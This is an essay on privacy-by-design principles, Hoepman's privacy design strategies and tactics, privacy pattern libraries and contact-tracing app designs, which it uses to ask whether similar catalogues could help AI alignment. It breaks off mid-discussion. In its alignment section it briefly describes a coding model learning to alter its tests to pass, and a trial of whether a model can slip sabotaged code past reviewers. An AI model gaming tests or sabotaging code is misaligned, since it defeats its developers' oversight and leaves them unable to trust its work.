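# What Privacy Engineering's Design Catalogues Could Teach AI Alignment Practice

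## Privacy by design, AI alignment and the problem of vague principles

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start. A hospital that practises it decides who may open a patient's file, and how to log each access, before it installs the database. Cryptographers worked out the first techniques in the 1980s, a Canadian regulator condensed the idea into seven principles in 2009, and the European Union later made it a legal duty. Engineers found the principles hard to build from, so some wrote catalogues, which are organised lists of named approaches and solutions for designers to consult.

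Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They have published a lot about how an AI model should behave, but much less shared guidance on how to make it behave that way. Whether they should copy the privacy catalogues depends partly on how well those catalogues worked.

### From cryptography to seven principles

A privacy-enhancing technology is a specific technique, such as encryption, that protects personal data. The cryptographer David Chaum pioneered the field with a 1981 scheme for untraceable email and later schemes for untraceable payments. Before Chaum's work, security engineers had mostly defended a system's owner against outsiders and misbehaving users, as Dewitte recounts in *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (2023). Researchers inspired by Chaum began to treat the owner's design choices as a source of risk. By 1997, German law required online services to choose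 and design equipment that collected little or no personal data.

The techniques still spread slowly. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), in a report for ENISA, the EU's agency for network and information security, found that the techniques had not become a standard part of system design, apart from a few exceptions such as encryption. Developers focused on what a system had to do, and many knew little about privacy. Some people also seem to have thought that adding a privacy component to a finished system would be enough.

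Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, wanted privacy to shape the whole system and the organisation around it. Who invented the phrase "privacy by design" is a little unclear: Cavoukian's office dates its own work to the 1990s, while Dewitte credits the term in this sense to Peter Hope-Tindall, the co-founder of a Canadian privacy company, in 1998. But it was Cavoukian who made it famous. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, a primer from January 2009, gives seven principles, which in plain words are these:

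1. Proactive not reactive: prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them.
2. Privacy as the default setting: protect people who do nothing to protect themselves.
3. Privacy embedded into design: make it part of the system's core and not an add-on.
4. Full functionality: look for designs that serve privacy and other legitimate goals together, without needless trade-offs.
5. End-to-end security: keep data secure from collection to destruction.
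6. Visibility and transparency: let outsiders verify that the system works as promised.
7. Respect for user privacy: put the individual's interests first, with clear notices and usable options.

Regulators quickly endorsed the list. In October 2010 the world's data protection commissioners, meeting in Jerusalem, unanimously passed a resolution that recognised privacy by design as an essential part of privacy protection and invited members to promote the seven principles in law and policy. The US Federal Trade Commission recommended the approach in 2012. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, makes data protection by design a binding duty.

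### What an engineer can do with a principle

A team that runs an online shop has to decide how long to keep customers' delivery addresses. It could delete them after thirty days, or encrypt them and keep them for ten years. Both options involve planning ahead, so the team could call either one proactive, and the principle "proactive not reactive" gives it no reason to prefer one.

*The 7 Foundational Principles*, Cavoukian's longer guide to implementation, spells out what being proactive implies. Senior management should commit to high standards, users and stakeholders should share that commitment, and the organisation should have established methods for recognising poor privacy designs before they do damage. The last of these comes closest to engineering, but Cavoukian names no method there. This is reasonable advice for a chief executive, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to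 do about the addresses.

Some of the other principles are more helpful. Under "Privacy as the default setting", for example, a social network that lets people choose who sees their photos should start them on the most private option. Still, Danezis and colleagues fairly describe the seven principles as "characterising properties rather than instructions for specific measures".

Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz raised an early engineering objection in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011). They argued that the principles of privacy by design were too vague to engineer from and lacked a technical starting point. They proposed starting from data minimisation, which means collecting and exposing as little personal data as the purpose allows. Claudia Diaz presented the argument that November in an Oxford Internet Institute seminar of the same name.

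Two case studies supported the argument. In an electronic petition, the provider needs to see the votes but not who cast them, so the design hides identities. A road-toll operator has to know who the drivers are in order to bill them, so the design hides where they drove instead. Both systems minimise data, but they hide nearly opposite things. Diaz concluded that this work takes engineering expertise and an analysis of the particular context, and warned against reducing it to checklists that a company could complete for compliance while leaving the risks in place.

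The complaint about a missing starting point is only partly fair to Cavoukian. None of the seven headings mentions data minimisation, but the longer guide puts it under the second principle and recommends that designers begin with transactions that identify nobody. The case studies raise a stronger objection, because they suggest that an engineer who accepts data minimisation still has most of the work to do.

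Diaz and Cavoukian also disagree about trade-offs. Diaz thinks designers must balance competing interests, whereas Cavoukian's fourth principle treats most such conflicts as avoidable. Diaz's view seems stronger. Danezis and colleagues point out that some laws require organisations to retain data they would otherwise minimise, and no architecture can both keep a record and delete it.

### Privacy according to whom?

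In 2019, Jörg Pohle, a researcher at a Berlin institute for internet and society, raised an objection that more technical detail would not answer. He argues in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* that privacy is an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher Walter Gallie's term for an idea whose meaning people go on disputing. Pohle compares promising privacy by design without defining privacy to promising "democracy by design" without specifying whether the democracy is direct or representative, parliamentary or presidential.

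The disagreement affects what people build. If privacy is secrecy, the system should prevent anyone from processing the data. If it is control over information about oneself, as the legal scholar Alan Westin held, processing may be fine so long as the person decides who learns what. Engineers and lawyers also differ about whom to guard against. Statisticians who anonymise data sets usually worry about an outside attacker, while in data protection law, Pohle notes, the organisation that holds the data is itself a potential attacker. A data set could therefore be safe from outsiders but not from the organisation that holds it.

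Pohle makes the same complaint about patterns and technical building blocks, many of which rest on requirements that their designers never disclosed. A catalogue can therefore be very precise and still leave the main question unanswered. Pohle proposes that people first state which idea of privacy they mean, then map which techniques satisfy which legal requirements. That map would be a kind of catalogue, but it would include the legal requirements each technique satisfies, which most catalogues omit.

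A reasonable defence of broad wording is that a general rule can outlive the technology it first governed. According to Dewitte, policymakers saw privacy by design as a "flexible tool" for regulating complex uses of data. Cavoukian's office applied the same seven principles to surveillance cameras on public transport and to smart electricity meters, whereas a list of techniques approved in 2009 would have become outdated.

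A 2008 judgment supports the reply. A woman in Finland being treated for HIV at the hospital where she worked complained that colleagues had been able to open her file. She could not prove it, because the hospital's patient register logged only the five most recent consultations, and the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. The European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The article's drafters finished their work in 1950 and can hardly have had electronic patient registers in mind, but their wording still covered one.

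But the judges ruled after the harm had occurred. Nobody designing the register could have worked out from Article 8 how many consultations to log. Broad rules seem useful for judging systems but poor for building them, which is a reason to supplement them with more specific guidance rather than discard them.

### The ladder from principle to pattern

In *Privacy Design Strategies* (2013), the Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman wrote that programmers writing the final code had numerous privacy-enhancing technologies to choose from, but designers at the stage before had fewer aids. At the start of a project, when the largest choices are open, he wrote, the developer "stands basically empty handed". He proposed eight strategies to fill this gap.

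The resulting vocabulary runs from general to specific. A principle is a broad statement of what a design should respect, with no instructions for how to do so. A strategy is a basic approach to reaching a design goal. Hoepman gives the example of crossing a river, which someone could do by building a bridge, taking a ferry or learning to fly. A tactic is one way of carrying out a strategy. A pattern is a written description of a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, including its context and drawbacks.

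Suppose an online wine shop must check that a customer is an adult. The relevant principle is privacy as the default setting, and one strategy for applying it is to handle personal data in as little detail as possible. Under that strategy, Hoepman's (2022) booklet for practitioners, *Privacy Design Strategies*, lists a tactic called "summarise", which here means recording "over eighteen" instead of a date of birth. The attribute-based credential is a pattern that fits. A body the shop trusts, such as a town hall, issues the customer a digital credential. The customer uses it to prove that they are over eighteen without revealing anything else, and the shop cannot tell whether two proofs came from the same person. Idemix is one cryptographic technology that implements this pattern.

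Real entries do not fit these levels so neatly. Hoepman files attribute-based credentials under a different strategy, hiding data, and admits that an earlier draft of the 2013 paper wrongly classed them as a technology. What counts as a strategy also depends on the goal. If the goal is to build a bridge, suspending the deck and supporting it from below are alternative strategies, arches are a pattern, and bricks are a technology.

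Colesky, Hoepman and Hillen added tactics later, in *A Critical Analysis of Privacy Design Strategies* (2016). They collected over a hundred privacy patterns, matched them to the eight strategies, and saw room for a level of approaches narrower than the strategies but broader than the patterns.

The pattern format comes from architecture. In a 1977 book, the architect Christopher Alexander and colleagues set out 253 recurring problems in towns and buildings, each with the core of a solution that builders could reuse and carry out differently each time. Software engineers later adopted the format. Their "iterator" pattern lets a program go through the items in a collection regardless of how they are stored. A typical entry gives the pattern's name, purpose, context, implementation and expected side effects. Privacy Patterns, an online library, credits both Alexander and the software tradition,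 and aims to standardise the field's language as well as document common solutions.

Software patterns recorded tried practice, but in 2013 Hoepman knew of few privacy patterns that anyone had described as patterns, and he had to infer others from existing technologies.

### Alignment, alignment design and the safety case

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. This is difficult because developers train a modern AI model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they meant. For example, a model that is rewarded when software passes its tests may learn to alter the tests.

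Alignment design is the set of choices in training, specification, access and oversight meant to make an AI system behave as intended. With the coding model, the developers could reward honest reports of failure, state in writing that the tests are off limits, withhold permission to edit the test files, and have someone review the changes. These measures differ in the resources they need and in how they can fail, so a developer has to choose among them or combine them.

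A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI. For the coding model, the claim might be that it will not get sabotaged code past a particular company's reviewers. The evidence might be a trial in which skilled testers tried to do that and failed. The safety case must also include reasons why the testers' failure is a good guide to what the model could manage. Writing this down lets other people check the argument and the evidence, though it does not make the model safer.

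AI developers also have principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution for them, a long statement of how it wants Claude to act and why. Among other things, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. This is much more specific than "proactive not reactive", but a developer at another company who shares the aim cannot learn from the constitution which training examples produce this disposition, which permissions to withhold in case the training fails, or what test would reveal the failure.

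The parallel with Cavoukian is imperfect because Anthropic also uses the constitution in training Claude, which makes it partly a tool, whereas a database can't learn from the seven principles. Still, training on a text is one method among several, and only experiments can establish how well it works. Pohle's question also applies to AI, because a model's developers and its users may intend different things.

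Privacy engineers have had named strategies for more than ten years, long enough to check whether cataloguing strategies, tactics and patterns has improved privacy practice. Would similar catalogues improve alignment design, where engineers need to know their options and the drawbacks of each, or safety cases, where reviewers need reasons to believe a claim about a particular system?

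## The eight privacy design strategies and their tactics

Hoepman derived his strategies from the law rather than from systems that already protected privacy well, because he found in 2013 that engineers had little experience of building such systems. He circulated the derivation as a preprint in 2012, revised it in 2013 and published a shorter version in 2014. Its steps are explicit enough to check, and some are sounder than others.

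### From legal duties to a database table

Hoepman first gathered the legal duties from the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, and a 2012 draft of the GDPR. The longer version of the paper also covers ISO 29100, an international privacy standard with eleven principles. These sources overlap a good deal. Hoepman complained that three of the ISO principles more or less describe data minimisation.

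Next he dropped every duty that system design cannot affect. An organisation with no lawful reason to process someone's data can't acquire one by improving its software, for example. Ten requirements survived:

- purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purpose stated at the start
- data minimisation
- data quality
- transparency
- people's rights to see, correct and erase their data
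- the right to be forgotten
- adequate protection
- data portability, which lets people take a copy of their data elsewhere
- notification of data breaches
- provable compliance

To turn these into engineering advice, he needed a simple model of a computer system. He looked at the legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy violations but found its categories too fine, because many of them involve the same technical methods. He chose a database table in which each row is a person and each column is an attribute, such as a birth date. Data protection law, he argued, was "pretty much written with such a database model in mind".

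Four of the strategies apply the legal requirements to the table itself. The designer can store fewer rows and columns (minimise), keep data collected for different purposes in separate tables that are hard to link (separate), replace individual rows with group totals (aggregate, later renamed abstract), and conceal what remains from other parties (hide). The other four concern the people described in the table and the organisation that holds it. People should know about the data held on them (inform) and have some say over it (control). The organisation should have a privacy policy and make sure that staff and software follow it (enforce), and should be able to prove this (demonstrate).

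Hoepman then ran two checks. The first replaced the table with a stream of data, since some systems, such as sensor networks, produce too much data to store. For a stream, minimising means keeping only part of it, separating means splitting it and processing the parts in different places, and aggregating means combining or compressing it. Hiding could mean encrypting it in transit. The other four strategies stay the same, which is only mildly reassuring because they hardly depend on the data model.

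For the second check, he marked how well each strategy covers each of the ten requirements. Every requirement had at least one strategy that covered it "to a large extent". The check is partly circular, because he had derived the strategies from the same requirements. It shows that he dropped none of the requirements in deriving the strategies, but not that those ten were the right ones to start from.

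The four data strategies largely cover only one of the ten requirements, data minimisation. The other nine depend mainly on the process strategies, and Hoepman credits the enforce strategy alone with four of them. A team that used only the data strategies, the technical half of the list that engineers probably like best, would therefore leave most of the legal requirements unaddressed.

### Four strategies for data and four for process

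The definitions have changed a little since 2013. In the 2022 booklet, Hoepman defines minimise as limiting the processing of personal data as much as possible. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, using and sharing, so the strategy also applies to data an organisation already has. In 2014 the Dutch bank ING planned to let other companies target advertisements at its customers based on their transactions. The bank needed the transaction records to run the accounts, but not to target advertisements. Customers were furious, and ING backed down.

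Separate means processing personal data in different places, physically or logically, so that nobody can easily combine it into a profile. For example, Apple's iOS 10 grouped a user's photos by face on the phone instead of sending them to a server.

Abstract means limiting the detail. An electricity grid operator needs to know a whole street's current usage to keep the grid stable, and a supplier needs one household's total over, say, three months to send a bill. Neither needs to know when a particular household uses electricity.

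The Hide strategy means protecting data from exposure, or making it unlinkable or unobservable. Data is unlinkable when an observer can see it but can't tell whose it is, and unobservable when the observer can't tell that it exists. A messaging service with end-to-end encryption hides the content of messages from the company that carries them, but it may still expose who is writing to whom.

Inform means telling people, clearly and in time, what the organisation does with their data and why. Control means giving them an adequate say in it. Hoepman treats the two as a pair because information is of little use to people who can't act on it, and they need it to give meaningful consent.

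Enforce means committing to a privacy policy and backing it with technical controls, staff and training. Demonstrate means being able to show outsiders, mainly regulators, that the organization has done this.

Process strategies need design work too. Hoepman and some students once tested their legal right to see the data that companies held on them. One student's mobile phone company called to ask whether he really wanted to go ahead, because answering would take hours if not days. The company had presumably never built a way to find all the data it held on a customer.

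The division into data and process goes back to 2009, when Sarah Spiekermann and Lorrie Faith Cranor distinguished privacy-by-architecture from privacy-by-policy. *Towards a Principled Approach for Engineering Privacy by Design* (Alshammari and Simpson, 2016) describes both approaches. The first relies on structural choices that reduce how far data can identify people, and the second on rules for handling the data, with mechanisms to enforce them. Hoepman reads Spiekermann and Cranor as saying that a company had to choose one or the other. He disagreed, because an architecture will hardly ever guarantee full privacy and a policy alone isn't enough. His booklet tells teams to go through all eight strategies in turn, treating each as a question about the design.

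### The tactics

"How can we hide this data?" is still a broad question. In 2016, Colesky, Hoepman and Hillen added tactics that narrow it down. They also rewrote the definitions of the strategies. The old definition of hide was to keep personal data and its interrelationships "hidden from plain view". The new one, in the workshop slides of Colesky and colleagues, lists four ways of preventing exposure, applies them to any storage, sharing or operation, and limits them by the purposes people have agreed to. The three also renamed aggregate as abstract, because misuse by others had given the word "aggregation" a bad name.

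The poster by Colesky and colleagues lists 25 tactics. The explanations in the table follow Hoepman's 2022 booklet, except those for "maintain" and "uphold", which follow the patterns the poster lists under those two tactics.

| Strategy | Tactics in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Minimise | Exclude (refuse irrelevant people or attributes); select (accept only relevant ones); strip (remove data as soon as its use ends); destroy (erase data beyond recovery) |
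| Separate | Distribute (spread processing over systems with no single controller); isolate (use separate databases under one controller) |
| Hide | Restrict (limit access); mix (conceal data among other data); obfuscate (make data unreadable without a key); dissociate (break links between people, events and data) |
| Abstract | Summarise (use a coarser attribute, such as an age band); group (record group figures instead of individual ones) |
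| Inform | Supply (publish what the organisation does with data); notify (alert people when it happens); explain (give reasons in plain language) |
| Control | Consent (ask first); choose (offer a usable service to people who refuse); update (let people correct data); retract (let people withdraw data) |
| Enforce | Create (adopt a privacy policy); maintain (keep it up to date); uphold (make systems obey it) |
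| Demonstrate | Audit (check logs and procedures); log (keep records of what the system did); report (give the results to the regulator) |

The tactics added more to some strategies than to others. In 2013 Hoepman knew of no patterns for "separate" or "control", but these two strategies now had six tactics between them. "Distribute" is useful to a designer because it adds to "separate" the condition that no single organisation should control all the parts. "Create" mostly repeats the requirement in "enforce" that an organisation write a policy.

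The list of tactics has since grown to 26. The booklet adds "perturb" to the "abstract" strategy. Perturbing means using an approximate value or adding random noise, such as reporting a position near the true one. The booklet also renames "log" as "record" and extends it to the reasons for design decisions. "Maintain" and "uphold" have roughly swapped meanings, so two teams could use the same word for different jobs without noticing. In 2016 the patterns under "maintain" dealt with keeping a policy current, and those under "uphold" dealt with software that enforces it. In the booklet, "maintain" covers the technical and organisational controls, and "uphold" covers regular review.

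### One contact-tracing app, designed twice

In 2020 many governments wanted a phone app that would warn people who had been near someone infected with Covid-19. In most designs, each phone used Bluetooth to broadcast a random-looking identifier, changed it often, and stored the identifiers it received from nearby phones. When someone tested positive, the system had to work out whose phones had been close to theirs.

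In a central design, such as the OpenTrace system behind Singapore's app, a server issues the identifiers and keeps a permanent pseudonym for each user. If a diagnosed user agrees, their phone uploads all the identifiers it has *received*. The server works out whose they were and warns those people.

*Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) proposed DP-3T, which uses the opposite arrangement. Phones create their own identifiers. A diagnosed user uploads the data needed to reconstruct the identifiers their phone has *sent*. Every other phone downloads this data and checks it against its own records.

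In the simplest version of DP-3T, each phone holds a secret number called a seed, and replaces it every day:

SK(today) = H(SK(yesterday))

H is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The phone generates (24 × 60) / L identifiers from each day's seed and broadcasts them in random order, each for L minutes. Developers can choose L. Troncoso and colleagues use 15 minutes in their calculations, which gives 96 identifiers a day. Phones and the server delete their data after 14 days. Even if a phone met a hundred others in every 15-minute period, it would need only about 6.1 megabytes to store what it received.

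A diagnosed user uploads the seed for their first contagious day. Anyone who has it can calculate the identifiers for that day and the days after, but not for earlier days, because nobody can run H backwards. The phone then picks a new random seed, so the upload doesn't make the user traceable in future.

Applying the eight strategies to both designs gives the following comparison.

| Strategy | Central database | DP-3T |
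|---|---|---|
| Minimise | The server receives a diagnosed user's contacts | The server receives only a diagnosed user's own seed |
| Separate | One server does the matching for everyone | Each phone does its own matching |
| Abstract | The server receives the time and duration of contacts | Phones keep the day of each contact, and the server receives no contacts |
| Hide | Identifiers change, but the server can link them | Identifiers change, and only the phone can link them unless its owner uploads a seed |
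| Inform | The server identifies exposed people and warns them | The phone estimates the risk and warns its owner |
| Control | A diagnosed user agrees to upload, and the server then learns who the contacts are | A diagnosed user agrees to upload, and contacts decide whether to call the health authority |
| Enforce | The operator has to prevent misuse of contact records | The operator has to accept uploads only from people with a real diagnosis |
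| Demonstrate | The operator has to show what happens to the contact records | The operator has to show that the app follows the published design |

The "separate" strategy accounts for most of the difference. Once the phones do the matching, the server doesn't need anyone's contacts, so the gains under "minimise" and "hide" follow almost automatically. A central server can combine the uploads of several diagnosed users into a map of who met whom, which will include people who never tested positive, while the DP-3T server never has the information to do this. Retention doesn't distinguish the two designs, since a central operator could also delete everything after 14 days.

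There is no sign that the DP-3T team used Hoepman's list. They reasoned from Article 25, a set of functional requirements, and a threat model that covered adversaries from curious users to governments. Two of them, Carmela Troncoso and Seda Gürses, had co-written the 2011 paper that argued for data minimisation. Hoepman cites that paper when he explains the minimise strategy, so any influence probably ran from them to him. The example shows that the eight strategies can describe a good design after the fact. Finding out whether they help people produce one requires studies of working engineers.

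### What the list could not decide

In the simple version of DP-3T, anyone who downloads a diagnosed user's seed can tell that all of that person's identifiers came from the same phone. Someone with Bluetooth receivers in several places could then work out where the person had been while contagious.

Troncoso and colleagues offer a second version that prevents this. It publishes a compressed set of scrambled identifiers instead of a seed, and it lets users leave out periods such as Monday morning. But it needs 2,880 bytes per patient instead of 36. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases in a day, every phone would have had to download about 17 megabytes a day instead of 0.2. Both versions apply the hide strategy, and the catalogue doesn't help a team decide whether the better hiding is worth the extra data.

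Deciding whom to hide data from is harder, and Hoepman conceded in 2013 that his strategy "does not directly say from whom the data should be hidden". A technically skilled user of DP-3T can modify the app to record when it received each identifier, then compare those times with a diary of whom they met. If a published identifier matches one received at 10:11, and they were with only one colleague then, they have learned that colleague's diagnosis. A central design conceals when and how often a contact took place, so the attacker would have to register many accounts and use each for a short period. DP-3T therefore hides more from the authorities than a central design does, but less from a nosy colleague.

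Hoepman wrote in his original paper that the separate strategy calls for distributed processing instead of centralised solutions. Yet in *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus*, Hoepman (2021) proposed two contact-tracing protocols that he calls semi-centralised. His main reason was that tracing works only if infected people's contacts isolate quickly. A health authority with a complete list of contacts can act at once, whereas a decentralised system depends on people reporting to the authority after a warning. He also noted that others disputed the privacy advantage of decentralised designs.

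His first protocol uses encryption to make up for some of the lost separation. Each phone encrypts its owner's identity so that only the health authority can decrypt it, then encrypts the result again so that only the nearby phone can remove the outer layer. The nearby phone removes that layer and stores the rest, which it can't read. If its owner tests positive and agrees, it sends the stored identities to the authority. The authority learns who has been near an infected person, but it gets no contact lists from anyone else.

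This design and DP-3T are both defensible. A team could carefully apply all eight strategies and arrive at either. To choose between them, the team would need to know how much speed matters for this disease and how much people trust their health authority.

The list also could not help decide whether to build the app at all. Hoepman thinks that contact-tracing systems "*are* a mass surveillance tool by definition", however carefully somebody designs them. He worked on one partly because governments seemed likely to want an app anyway, and he thought they should have the least problematic version available. That is a political judgement, and the catalogue applies only after somebody has made it, because Hoepman had set aside the legitimacy of processing at the second step of his derivation.

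### Gaps and overlaps

Comparing the eight strategies with rival lists is one way to test whether they are complete. *Exploring the Relationships between Privacy by Design Schemes and Privacy Laws* (2022) compares them with six that Rost and Bock proposed in 2011: availability, integrity, confidentiality, transparency, unlinkability and the ability to intervene. Four of the six fit fairly clearly into Hoepman's list, with confidentiality and unlinkability under hide, transparency under inform, and the ability to intervene under control.

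Availability (people who need the data can get it) and integrity (the data stays correct) have no strategy of their own. Enforce only requires an organisation to follow its policy, though Hoepman credits it with data quality and adequate protection and could argue that it covers both. A hospital team could work through all eight strategies and still build a system that loses a patient's allergy record, because none of them would prompt the team to check for that risk. Rost and Bock's list also has gaps, most obviously the lack of a heading for collecting less data.

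Starting from law and a database has another drawback. Hoepman acknowledged that he had left out philosophical, sociological and values-based perspectives, and suggested that someone find out whether they would change the list. Contact tracing apps are a reason to think they might. Hoepman names several worries about the apps that have little to do with how the data is stored. Some people have no suitable smartphone, an employer or a government might make the app compulsory, a warning might have consequences for the person who receives it, and frequent false alarms could teach people to ignore real ones. A designer who pictures the system as a table of personal data will see few of these problems, because they concern what happens to people after the data has been used.

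Other methods start from what could go wrong. Alshammari and Simpson analyse three, including LINDDUN. Engineers using LINDDUN draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and match its elements against seven types of threat. One type is detectability, where an outsider learns something from the mere existence of data. In DP-3T, for example, only diagnosed users upload seeds, so an internet provider could infer a diagnosis from an upload without reading it. The designers therefore made every phone send dummy uploads. A team working from Hoepman's list might reach the same solution through the word "unobservable", but a threat analysis would point them to the exact connection at risk.

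Still, starting from the law is useful because companies have to meet their legal duties anyway. A strategy that matches one of those duties is easier to get funded than one based on a philosophical idea of privacy.

Overlap between the strategies is easier to establish. Hoepman files pseudonyms under both minimise and hide. Other techniques have moved from one strategy to another. In 2013 he listed adding noise under hide, but by 2022 it was under abstract. He treated k-anonymity (making each record fit at least *k* different people) as a form of aggregation. Colesky and colleagues list it under hide, and the 2022 booklet puts it back under abstract. Access control began under enforce and is now the restrict tactic of hide.

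Colesky and colleagues recognise that some of the data strategies are similar, and suggest distinguishing them by how they affect a privacy violation. Minimise and abstract reduce its *impact*, because there is less data or less detail to expose, while separate and hide reduce its *likelihood*. This rule of thumb is helpful but imperfect, because an organisation that never collects a birth date also reduces the likelihood of leaking it to zero.

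The overlap does no harm when a team is looking for ideas, since listing pseudonyms under two headings makes an engineer more likely to find them. But if an auditor counts strategies to judge how well a company protects privacy, the company could claim two for a single measure.

### Protection by construction and protection by conduct

Hoepman's booklet contains the simplest argument for minimise: "Nothing can go wrong with data you do not collect". Nobody can steal or sell it, and a court can't order a company to hand it over. This is protection by construction, meaning the system lacks the data or the ability that a violation would require. With protection by conduct, the data exists, and people stay safe because those who hold it keep behaving well.

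Troncoso and colleagues designed their contact-tracing system without trusting its server to protect privacy, so even someone who seized the server would not find a record of who met whom. The operator of a central server can sincerely promise to use its records only for public health, but a later government may decide to use them for something else. In Singapore, which used a central design, the police gained access to the app's data for law enforcement.

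The process strategies all depend on people keeping the privacy notice accurate, answering requests, training new staff and reading the logs for as long as the data exists. Alshammari and Simpson argue that compliance mechanisms are not enough on their own to address the concerns that arise when an organisation collects and keeps large amounts of personal data.

The four data strategies don't all protect by construction, and their tactics are a better guide to which protections do. Excluding data works by construction, while stripping it out later works only if somebody sets up the deletion and it runs. Distributing data among independent parties is much stronger than isolating it in two databases with the same owner, who can join them again. Restricting access, although it now belongs to the hide strategy, depends almost entirely on the people who grant the permissions.

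Privacy protection built into a system's design also depends on people leaving that design alone. Hoepman describes Apple's system for finding lost devices, which appears to keep the locations of the phones that help in the search secret even from Apple. But he says that with a single software update, Apple could start collecting the location of every device it makes. The DP-3T team assume that their developers won't tamper with the app, because outsiders could detect it. They also point out that people who eavesdrop on Bluetooth signals to discover who is infected would often be breaking European law, so part of the protection depends on how people behave.

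Even so, it is easier to watch for a change to a public app than for an employee searching a private database. That seems the best reason to prefer construction where it is available.

Often a system can't avoid holding personal data. A hospital can't treat patients without records, and a shop can't deliver a parcel without an address. A designer can then at least ask, for each tactic, who would have to misbehave for it to fail and whether anybody would notice.

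## Privacy patterns and how a team chooses among them

A team that adopts a tactic such as "retract", which means letting people withdraw data, still has to design the screens, the database and the default settings. A good pattern helps with that work, but the public libraries are uneven and give a team little help in deciding which patterns its system needs.

### One entry, field by field

The online library Privacy Patterns has an entry called *Decoupling content and location information visibility*, which covers a common problem with photo-sharing services. Somebody has sensibly suggested renaming it "Retroactive Location Sharing". The library files the entry under the control strategy and the retract tactic.

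The first field is the *context*, the situation in which the pattern applies. Here, people share content on a social service, and the app they use may attach a location to it. The *problem* is that users worry about disclosing where they were but also like having their content organised by place.

The *forces* are the considerations that make the problem hard. Here, location reveals a lot about someone's daily life, but users don't want to choose privacy settings every time they post or to switch off sharing altogether. This field is useful because it rules out the two obvious solutions, asking every time and asking once.

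The *solution* is to record the location by default, show it to nobody, and let the user decide later who may see it. In the basic version, the user picks the permitted viewers from a list. In the extended version, the user's device encrypts the location before uploading it, so the service can't read it. If the user later shares the location, the device decrypts it and sends it to the service in as much detail as the user chooses.

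The *consequences* include benefits and liabilities. The main benefit is that users can ignore the settings while posting. One liability is that people tend to leave settings alone, so few may ever share a location. Another is that the company still receives every location in the basic version, so users have to trust it. Within this one pattern, a designer therefore has to choose between protection that relies on the company's conduct and protection built into the system.

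The entry ends with examples (Flickr, Twitter and Facebook, which all use the basic version), related patterns, and its source, a 2007 study of photo sharing. A team must combine the pattern with Lawful Consent, because the service records locations before the user has decided anything. The team can also use Private Link, which lets a user share an item with particular people who haven't logged in.

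The list of related patterns omits Privacy Patterns' *Strip Invisible Metadata*, which gives nearly the opposite advice. Its solution is to strip uploaded files of data that users can't see, which would include a photo's coordinates. A service could reconcile the two patterns by removing whatever it can't clearly show to users and keeping the locations they want. But neither entry links to the other, though both use Twitter as an example. A team browsing the library's "location" tag would find the advice to strip the data but not the advice to keep it and hide it.

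The entry on stripping metadata is also unfinished. It has no consequences field, it still contains the note "TODO: add screenshots", and it refers to a pattern called Preview Shared Data that isn't in the library's index.

### How people build and maintain the libraries

Radboud University's copy of Privacy Patterns lists 72 patterns alphabetically, each with a short summary. Tags connect many entries to strategies and tactics. The contributors come from one company and from universities and research institutes in Europe, Ecuador and the United States. Privacy Patterns credits grants from American agencies and the EU.

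Each entry in Privacy Patterns is a text file on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together, and anyone can propose a change. According to a copy of the project's instructions, the project relies on one contributor to run the process that publishes changes after a review. The instructions also mention designers of location-based services as the intended readers, which probably explains why location comes up so often.

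The entries carry no revision dates, but their examples suggest that parts of the library are old. Privacy Patterns' *Location Granularity* describes collecting or sharing a location only as precisely as the service requires. Its examples include Fire Eagle, a Yahoo service that closed more than ten years ago, and Geode, an experimental Firefox feature that predates the standard way for websites to request a location. The advice still applies, since a local weather site needs only a postcode, but an engineer who wants a working implementation to copy will have to look elsewhere.

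Waidelich and Schuster (2024), in *Privacy Patterns Analysis*, identified 580 patterns in 73 academic papers, about eight times as many as the library lists. They classified the patterns by type, strategy and tactic, and described the research as significantly fragmented. Some of the 580 may duplicate each other. Even the much smaller library has three separate entries about using icons to explain privacy policies, as well as entries on colour codes and warning labels that serve much the same purpose.

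In *Exploring the Maturity of Privacy Patterns*, a case study of 13 patterns, Waidelich and Schuster (2024) attributed the limited use of patterns partly to the lack of a central place to find them and of support for choosing between them. New catalogues are still published separately. *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) presents eight user interface patterns drawn from a review of 102 works and interviews with 15 practitioners. These may well be better grounded than much of the older material, but the catalogue is also another place designers have to look.

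The existing patterns are unevenly spread across the strategies. Al-Momani, Balenson and colleagues, in *Navigating Privacy Patterns in the Era of Robotaxis*, counted the patterns in the main library in 2024:

| Strategy | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| Inform | 33 |
| Control | 22 |
| Hide | 11 |
| Minimise | 4 |
| Enforce | 4 |
| Separate | 3 |
| Abstract | 1 |
| Demonstrate | 0 |

Of the 78 patterns, 55 concern telling people about data or giving them some control over it. This is surprising, because the field's engineers have argued since 2011 that design should start with data minimisation. One likely reason is that a privacy dashboard or consent form looks similar on any website, so it is easy to describe as a reusable solution, but the choice of which data to leave out depends much more on what the service does.

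### Forty-one patterns for a parked car

Even if a library were complete, current and free of duplicates, a team would still have to decide which entries to use.

Researchers at Cardiff University wanted to build a software assistant that would recommend privacy patterns to developers and explain its reasons. For this, Alkhariji, Alhirabi and colleagues (2020) compared 74 patterns with ten privacy-by-design schemes in *Synthesising Privacy by Design Knowledge Towards Explainable Internet of Things Application Designing*. The schemes included Cavoukian's seven principles, Hoepman's eight strategies, the eleven principles of ISO 29100, and 30 guidelines for connected devices. Two researchers judged whether each element of each scheme had inspired a given pattern fully, partly or not at all, and the team then settled the results through debate.

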